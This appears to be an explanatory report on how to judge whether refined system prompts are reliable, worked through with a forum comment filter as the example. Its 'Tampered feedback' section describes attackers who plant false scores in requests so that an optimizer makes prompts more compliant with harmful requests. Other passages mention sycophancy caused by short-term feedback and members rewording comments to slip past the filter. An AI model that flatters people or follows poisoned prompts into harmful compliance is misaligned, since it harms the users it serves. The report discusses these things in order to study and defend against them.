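The account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because the update combined several changes. The release decision more closely resembles prompt refinement, since people tried two versions and the one they liked was released. Those users hadn't necessarily missed a mistake in any single answer. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A reviewer who judges one reply at a time can do the same. OpenAI's first remedy was to change the system prompt, so it evidently expected wording alone to reduce sycophancy, and wording can presumably increase it too.

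### Outputs that argue for themselves

If a target model explains its answers, the explanation can change the reviewer's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI can shift opinions on British policy questions. Elite debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

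The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

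These systems had instructions to persuade, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A moderator can look at the comment directly, and a filter that answers only "Hide" or "Show" gives no argument. If the filter also gives reasons, however, a loop that rewards convincing ones may favour prompts that ask for more claims. Most of the persuasive effect faded within five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a moderator might approve the prompt the same afternoon. A sensible precaution is to hide the reason until the moderator has judged the comment.

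### When reviewers want different things

Reviewers can also disagree when they all see the same things. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that training methods usually treat a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. Their own method, which is also for training weights, estimates each person's reliability from the pattern of everyone's votes. It then measures how consistent the votes on each comparison are:

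s = 1 + P₁ log₂ P₁ + P₂ log₂ P₂

P₁ and P₂ are the two outputs' shares of the vote, with reliable voters counting for more. If all five voters are equally reliable, a unanimous vote gives s = 1, while a 3–2 vote gives s ≈ 0.03. A forum could use s to pick out comparisons that its moderators should discuss.

The method assumes that each comparison has one true preference, which Huang and colleagues treat as a statistical device for combining votes. This works when reviewers disagree because some are careless or tired. It works badly if three moderators want polite sneers hidden and two want them shown, because the method may rate the two as unreliable when they are consistently applying a different standard.

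No single prompt can satisfy all five moderators. A prompt that always hides sneers agrees with 60% of them. A vague compromise that hides a random 60% of sneers does worse, agreeing with a moderator 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

With three prompts, majority votes can even go in a circle. If one moderator ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The loop could keep replacing the prompt forever with a majority behind every change, and no single utility score of the kind APOHF estimates could represent the group's votes. Such a group needs to settle its policy before it refines the prompt, or use separate prompts for separate parts of the forum. Written reasons help because they show whether two moderators disagree about the rule or one of them missed something.

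### Tampered feedback

Some feedback may come from people who want to sabotage the loop. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) let an automatic optimizer refine a system prompt for 50 steps and measured how often the target model complied with harmful requests. The table gives the highest compliance rate at any step minus the starting rate.

| What the attacker did | Change in harmful compliance |
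|---|---|
| Supplied harmful requests | −2 points |
| Also replaced the real score with one that rewarded harm | +48 points |
| Put false scores inside the requests | +23 points |
| Did the same in a mostly harmless set of requests | +10 points |

Harmful requests alone didn't help the attacker when the real score measured helpfulness. When the score measured only correctness, these requests raised compliance by 18 points, so a narrow score can make a prompt less safe even if nobody tampers with it.

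Zhao and colleagues propose marking where each user's text begins and ends, so that the writer model can distinguish a real score from one that a user typed. This cut the 23-point increase to 7 points without lowering the helpfulness score. The marking does nothing if the attacker controls the real score. For that case, they suggest comparing several independent scores and looking for large differences.

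The forum should mark its members' comments in this way, because the writer model reads them. If the loop treats complaints as feedback, the marking wouldn't stop an organized group from flooding the forum with complaints about its opponents. Reading the final prompt is a useful extra check, since the wording of the compromised prompts that Zhao and colleagues print makes their purpose quite obvious. One tells the model to minimize refusals. An attacker who expected someone to read the prompt would probably make its purpose less obvious.

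### Remedies

Hiding which prompt produced which output takes little effort and keeps the moderator from favouring the newest version. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) similarly hides which model wrote each program, and it shows both results at the same moment so that speed doesn't affect the vote. Blinding removes a bias but doesn't reveal errors, so a moderator who compared the two forum prompts blind would still choose the worse one.

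Zhuo and colleagues also let people run the programs before they vote. They found that most judge models assessed code much more reliably when given the results of running it, but they didn't measure whether people improved in the same way. The students in Wen and colleagues' study and the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could run the code and still approved many faulty programs. Running code helps if the reviewer tries an input that exposes the fault.

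Specialist reviewers do better but still miss many errors. In a small study by Dissanayake and colleagues, six beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

With those rates, a reviewer would see an error rate of 15.1% for a prompt whose true rate is 15%, and 13.4% for one whose true rate is 10%. The first figure is nearly right only because false alarms happen to offset missed errors. The reviewer would see a difference of 1.7 points instead of 5, and would need roughly ten times as many outputs to detect it.

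The best evidence is for helping reviewers check facts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. On the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least confident, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Showing people search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did not do significantly better than people working alone, because they did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong.

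Combining several people's judgments also helped. Across all 1,918 sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. The best arrangement used the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and otherwise used the majority vote of people who had seen evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, and the AI alone 87.7%. But when Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

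For the forum, this suggests giving the moderator the earlier messages between two members, without a model's opinion of them. That would expose many of prompt B's hidden errors, which depend on old quarrels.

Critiques by a model can find errors that people miss, but their form matters. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal content had to choose the law it broke. When the AI was wrong, people chose correctly 28 percentage points more often with "evaluative" assistance, which presents evidence for and against the options, than with conventional explanations. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, so a reviewer still needs a list of what an output should contain. Litvak didn't measure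 false alarms, which could take up much of the time the critiques save.

A shared critique may also make reviewers agree too easily. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove the effect, but it would be safer for moderators to record their own verdicts before they read a critique.

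A forum can also measure how much its moderator misses by planting known errors in the review batch. If the moderator catches 10 of 30 and raises no false alarms, an observed error rate of 5% suggests a true rate of about 15%. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones, and nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't thought of.

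## What approved outputs say about outputs nobody reviewed

Suppose the forum's moderator catches every mistake. They review 60 verdicts from the final prompt, approve all of them, and let the filter handle the next 100,000 comments without review. The 60 approvals don't rule out thousands of mistakes among those comments.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the filter's failure rate, the probability that it gets a randomly chosen comment wrong. The probability that it gets n independent comments right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the failure rate were 10%, the filter would get 60 out of 60 comments right only 0.2% of the time, so a moderator who sees that result can practically rule that rate out. The moderator can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, because the filter would then get all 60 right 55% of the time.

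The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a probability of just 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean reviews | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 4,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 990 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

The true number of failures may be far lower than the limit. A single mistake among the 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the same formula to software that reads financial documents and finds that a limit below 1 in 1,000 requires about 2,995 clean cases. A limit below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean reviews, which would take 83 hours at ten seconds each.

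The formula assumes that the moderator reviews a random sample of the comments the filter will handle. Sixty comments from one quarrel resemble each other, so they provide much less evidence than 60 chosen at random. The formula also assumes that the moderator notices every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 9.7%. The target model must also behave the same way under test as in use. Finally, the prompt must be finished before the moderator sees the comments, so outputs reviewed during refinement don't qualify.

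### Luck in choosing a prompt

The moderator asks for revisions until the outputs look right, so a batch without errors partly reflects when they stopped. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has only a 4.6% chance of handling 60 fresh comments without an error. But if the writer model produces 20 prompts that are all this bad, and each handles its own 60 comments, there is a 61% chance that at least one makes no errors. The writer model can also produce an error-free batch more easily by writing rules for exactly the comments that the moderator complained about.

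Accuracy scores have the same problem. Take 20 prompts that are each truly 70% accurate, and score each one on 50 random items. The scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065

The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, or 0.70 + 1.87 × 0.065 ≈ 0.82. The winning prompt appears to be 82% accurate, although it is no better than the other 19. With 200 items per prompt it would appear to be 76% accurate, and with 1,000 items 73%.

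All the prompts usually run on the same items, so their scores tend to rise and fall together and differ less by luck. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates how much luck still matters in a GEPA run with 100 validation items. If nine candidates were all exactly as good as the starting prompt, the best would typically seem 2.6 points better, and in one case out of 20 it would seem at least 4.6 points better.

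*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, a task close to the forum's, and measured each prompt's accuracy on comments about the identity group it handled worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points over the starting prompt, but luck alone would have produced an average gain of 2.7 points. On another task, deciding whether two sentences contradict each other, the best gain was too large for luck to explain. A team therefore has to calculate how much luck could contribute before it can tell whether a prompt is better.

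Luck matters most when the prompts being compared differ little in quality. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the variation in prompts' scores into real differences between prompts and chance differences between responses. For instructions with exact output rules, such as word counts, the prompts really differed. For competition mathematics, chance variation was larger than the differences between prompts, and searching for a better prompt using the full set of 30 problems didn't help.

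### What happens when the loop reuses its test cases

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied loops in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four revisions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of test items. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 other items that the loop never used.

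The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the other items when it used 16 test items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. GEPA's validation score overstated its improvement by up to 26 points when it had only 16 validation items.

The first revision often helped, because the starting instructions were just one sentence long. After that, only 4% to 39% of revisions were real improvements, depending on the model and task, and the average revision made the instructions worse. A loop that keeps whatever scores higher on a few items will therefore accept some harmful revisions. A lucky score can also keep the current instructions in place, since a later revision has to beat that score on the same items.

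Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting revisions, including one that chose a revision on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half. None reliably improved the final instructions. Using more test items made the reported score more accurate, but it improved the final instructions for only one of the two tasks (sorting questions by type, not school mathematics).

### Testing once on held-out inputs

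The standard fix is to test the finished prompt once on a held-out set, which the loop has never used. Because the prompt can't change in response to those inputs and no one is choosing among several results, the score is correct on average, and if every output passes, the zero-failure bound applies.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this precaution is needed even though the target model isn't learning from the examples. The bias comes from choosing the prompt by its score on the same data.

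An experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) shows how much a contaminated test can inflate accuracy. The task was to decide whether a courtroom statement was hearsay. A refined prompt got 73.4% of 64 test questions right when the writer model hadn't seen them, and 95.3% when the writer model had received them as feedback. In the paper's main experiments, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions, compared with 5.2 on questions the loop never used. Reusing calibration examples probably also contributed to the fall in agreement from 80% to 51.9% for Wahi's judge.

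Sometimes the improvement disappears entirely. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) refined prompts for six tasks and tested them on separate questions. The refined prompts averaged about 74%, compared with 74.5% for the plain starting prompts.

If the moderator dislikes the held-out result, revises the prompt and tests it on the same comments again, those comments are no longer held out. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, avoided this by refining a prompt on 150 hospital notes, freezing its wording, and then using another 150 notes only once. Agreement between three versions of the prompt was about the same on both sets, which is good evidence that refinement hadn't fitted the prompt to the first 150 notes.

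A small held-out set removes the bias but not the noise. When Hu and Tang measured a loop's improvement on 64 fresh items, their estimates were right on average but individually off by about 6 points. A 5-point improvement on 64 forum comments is therefore too small to show whether the new prompt is better.

Collecting fresh comments for every decision may be impractical. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives lower bounds on improvement for agents that reuse a benchmark. For pass-or-fail tests, one of these bounds depends on how many results changed and what share of those improved. A revision that fixes 24 answers and breaks 6 therefore provides weaker evidence than one that fixes 18 and breaks none, although both have a net gain of 18.

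### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, deal with the choice among many prompts in a different way. They calculate an upper limit for every candidate and allow only prompts whose limit is acceptable. The user supplies:

- a set of candidate prompts;
- a sample of inputs like those the target model will receive;
- a loss function, which gives each output a number for how bad it is, usually from 0 to 1;
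- a risk measure, such as the average loss or the loss among the worst 10% of outputs;
- the highest acceptable risk, α, and the accepted probability of a false assurance, δ.

The method returns the prompts that pass, with this guarantee:

P(every returned prompt has a risk of at most α) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee is probabilistic because the sample drawn may happen to be easier than future inputs. It covers all the returned prompts at once, so the user can pick any of them, such as the most helpful, without weakening the guarantee.

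For average loss, the simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true average. With k candidates and n inputs, a prompt's upper limit is

observed average loss + √(ln(k/δ) / (2n))

Suppose the forum has 20 candidates, 1,000 labelled comments and δ = 0.05. The added margin is then about 5.5 percentage points. If the forum accepts an error rate of up to 10%, a prompt with an observed rate of 4% passes and one with 6% doesn't, although the second prompt's true rate may well be below 10%. Zollo and colleagues also use a more complicated inequality that gives a tighter limit.

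The chatbot experiment used 20 candidate system prompts and 3,500 user messages. The goal was 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies would have a toxicity score of no more than 0.05. The prompt with the highest helpfulness score failed this requirement on new messages, while the most helpful prompt that the method approved met it. But the guarantee allows up to 7.5% of replies to be toxic to any degree. The toxicity scores also come from an automatic classifier, which can misjudge what is toxic.

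The candidate prompts must be written before the user sees the sample, so the forum could let the loop produce 20 prompts with one set of comments and then apply the method with another. If no prompt passes, the method returns none, and the forum has to find better prompts or accept more risk. The guarantee also doesn't cover individual members, so the filter could meet the limit overall and still handle one member's comments badly.

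The basic method assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. Zollo and colleagues extend it to a known change in inputs, provided the user has unlabelled examples of the new kind and the right answer to any given input stays the same. In a test, they used ordinary messages to set an upper limit on the median toxicity score for deliberately hostile ones. The basic method's limit failed because it was 0.00078 and the actual median was 0.00083. The extended method's limit held, but at 0.01541 it was almost 19 times the actual median. A limit that loose is still useful if the forum's operators only need to know that the score is low.

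### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test with no failures doesn't distinguish comments the filter nearly got wrong from those it handled easily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) capture this difference by measuring the probability of a bad output for each test input, even if none has appeared. They then use these probabilities to forecast how high the probability will be for the riskiest inputs in a much larger set.

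The method assumes that if p is the riskiest input's probability of a bad output, −ln p tends to shrink by about the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 comments have at least a 0.1% chance of a wrong verdict, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least a 1% chance. Then −ln p has dropped by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another drop by a third gives 3.07, so the forecast chance is about 4.6% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and, by the same step, about 13% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest inputs in the test.

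One test of the method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts for the riskiest of 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. The method is accurate enough to flag problems that a clean test missed, but a factor of ten is a wide margin of error for deciding on a release.

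The forum's filter suits this method fairly well because it outputs a single word. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the forum can collect 1,000 insults and read off the probability of "Show" for each, without running the filter thousands of times per insult. The forecast still requires future insults to resemble those 1,000. Members who know about the filter may look for wordings that get past it, and Jones and colleagues didn't study such changes.

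*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies how often models give a rare bad output to the same input, using 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of the requests, but when the model answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

To estimate a rare failure rate with fewer samples, researchers alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, and then correct for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of those answers. The real rate is then 0.20/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates of about this size. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026)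 also makes the failure more common and extrapolates back. A forum that rents its target model can't alter the model's internal activity, so it would have to ask the provider for such estimates.

Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so testing one wording of an insult many times is a poor substitute for testing many insults. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reduces the work by concentrating tests on the kinds of input where failures cluster. The forum could do the same with sarcasm and polite sneers, but it would have to weight the results by how common such comments are to avoid overestimating the failure rate.

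### Correct answers that a revision breaks

To count regressions, Mitra and Mahmud followed individual test questions through refinement, with GPT-5 as the writer model and GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini as the target. These results compare the starting prompt with the final one:

| Task and target model | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 0 | +26.3 points |
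| Exact output rules, GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 2 | +23.8 points |
| Exact output rules, GPT-4o mini | 6 | 4 | +4.8 points |
| Exam questions, GPT-4o mini | 31 | 23 | +2.0 points |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 mini | 7 | 6 | +2.0 points |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o mini | 8 | 9 | −2.0 points |

Accuracy rose in seven of the nine combinations the researchers tested. In those seven, the final prompts fixed 90 answers and broke 46, about one for every two they fixed. Some of these changes are noise, but when the researchers reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 questions about output rules, only one result changed. The revised prompt for the same target model changed ten.

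In a small experiment on one task, hearsay, telling the writer model what its last revision broke reduced regressions on the training questions but didn't produce a better prompt. The researchers compared five runs that included such a report with five that didn't. With the report, an average of 3.1 of the 25 training questions changed between right and wrong in each round, compared with 5.2 without it, and regressions fell from 2.5 to 1.4 per round. Accuracy on the test questions still dropped by 5.3 points with the report, compared with 5.7 without it.

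The zero-failure bound also applies to regressions. To show with 95% confidence that a revised prompt breaks less than 1% of the verdicts the old prompt got right, the forum needs about 300 fresh comments that the old prompt judged correctly, and the new prompt has to judge all of them correctly too.

### When advice for one case reaches the others

A revision can also do harm where nobody looks for it. *Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) describes a system that lists the concepts and skills in each chapter of a school curriculum. When the output for a chapter failed an automatic check, a writer model revised the prompt and the system tried again. At first, the system also saved these revisions in its prompt for the whole subject. Advice for individual chapters built up in that prompt, including material on Egyptian fractions that later mathematics chapters also received.

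The researchers eventually stopped the system from saving revisions and cut the mathematics prompt by hand from 1,544 words to 356. The system then completed more chapters without human help, but the researchers had changed the models and the checks at the same time, so nobody can say how much the shorter prompt contributed.

Each revision made sense for the chapter that prompted it. A reviewer who saw only the new output for that chapter, and not the effect on geometry, would have had no reason to object. The forum runs the same risk if a quarrel about the budget leads to a rule that the filter also applies to comments about football. Testing a revision on a few similar comments, as Lee and Kahng's system does, shows whether the rule is too narrow for the budget quarrel, but only testing it on unrelated comments can show whether it does harm elsewhere.

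### New kinds of input

A failure rate depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose the filter gets 1% of ordinary comments wrong and 30% of those in a new slang. If the slang grows from nothing to a tenth of all comments, the overall failure rate rises from 1% to 3.9%, even though the prompt and the model haven't changed and the original test may have been sound.

If the forum reports results separately for each kind of comment, it can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of comments changes, but each kind needs enough comments of its own. A single figure for the worst group can also mislead. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, Marchenko and Somov found a prompt that raised accuracy for Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so the worst-language score rose by only 2.4 points.

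### A new target model

Replacing the target model can change many more outputs than rewording the prompt. Murin had two sizes of GPT-5.4 read the same 1,500 hospital notes and choose the main reason for admission from 47 categories. Given the same prompt, the two models chose different reasons for nearly half of the notes. Rewording the prompt for the larger model changed its choice for about one in eight. Murin had no correct answers to compare with, so these figures show how much the outputs changed but not whether they got worse.

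Updates to the same model can cause regressions too. Mitra and Mahmud cite a study of toxicity detection by Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in which 10.9% of individual predictions got worse when providers updated their models. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some predictions that had been right still became wrong.

A refined prompt may be of little use with a different model. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly improved Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the group it had handled worst. None of the gains carried over to GPT-4o mini or Qwen3 235B, and two of the prompts significantly reduced accuracy. If the original gains had been pure luck, the prompts should have had roughly no effect on the other models, so the losses suggest that refinement had fitted the prompts to Gemma.

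Other results are mixed. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving optimized prompts to other models reduced accuracy by 1.4% on average. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that prompts refined for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and sometimes did worse than the original prompt. *APO-DD* (2026) also reports that some prompts did worse than the starting prompt on a second model. In the most encouraging case, Gao and colleagues' prompts for a small Qwen3 model also helped a larger model of the same family.

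A prompt that greatly improves one model's results may not transfer well to others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) refined prompts for solving chess puzzles and tried each one on seven other models. The prompt refined for a model called Jev 1.13 improved the results of all seven. The prompt refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but worsened the results of five of the seven others.

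The forum should therefore retest its prompt on fresh comments whenever the model changes. It should also ask its provider for a fixed version of the model, because an update could otherwise end the guarantee without the forum knowing.

### The guarantees that remain

Several statements about unseen outputs survive, but each needs its own conditions:

| Statement | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence | The reviewer approves n fresh outputs from independent, randomly chosen inputs, and notices every failure. Nobody changes the prompt or model, and future inputs come from the same mix. |
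| The held-out score is correct on average | The team tests one finished prompt once, on inputs the loop never used. Grading is accurate, and the model and mix of inputs stay the same. |
| Every prompt that passes Prompt Risk Control has a risk of at most α, with confidence 1 − δ | The candidates exist before the team sees the test sample, and the loss function measures what matters. The model stays the same, and future inputs resemble the sample or change in a way the extended method covers. |
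| The failure rate among last month's outputs was below about 3/n, with 95% confidence | The reviewer checks n outputs chosen at random from that month, finds no failure, and would have noticed one. |

The last statement needs fewer assumptions because it concerns outputs that already exist. Any effects of new slang, a silent model update or different behaviour under test are already present in the outputs the moderator samples. If the forum handles 100,000 comments a month, checking a random 300 takes 50 minutes at ten seconds each. If all 300 verdicts are right, the month probably had fewer than about 1,000 mistakes. The check can't undo those mistakes or guarantee the next month's verdicts, but it limits how long a common failure is likely to go unnoticed.
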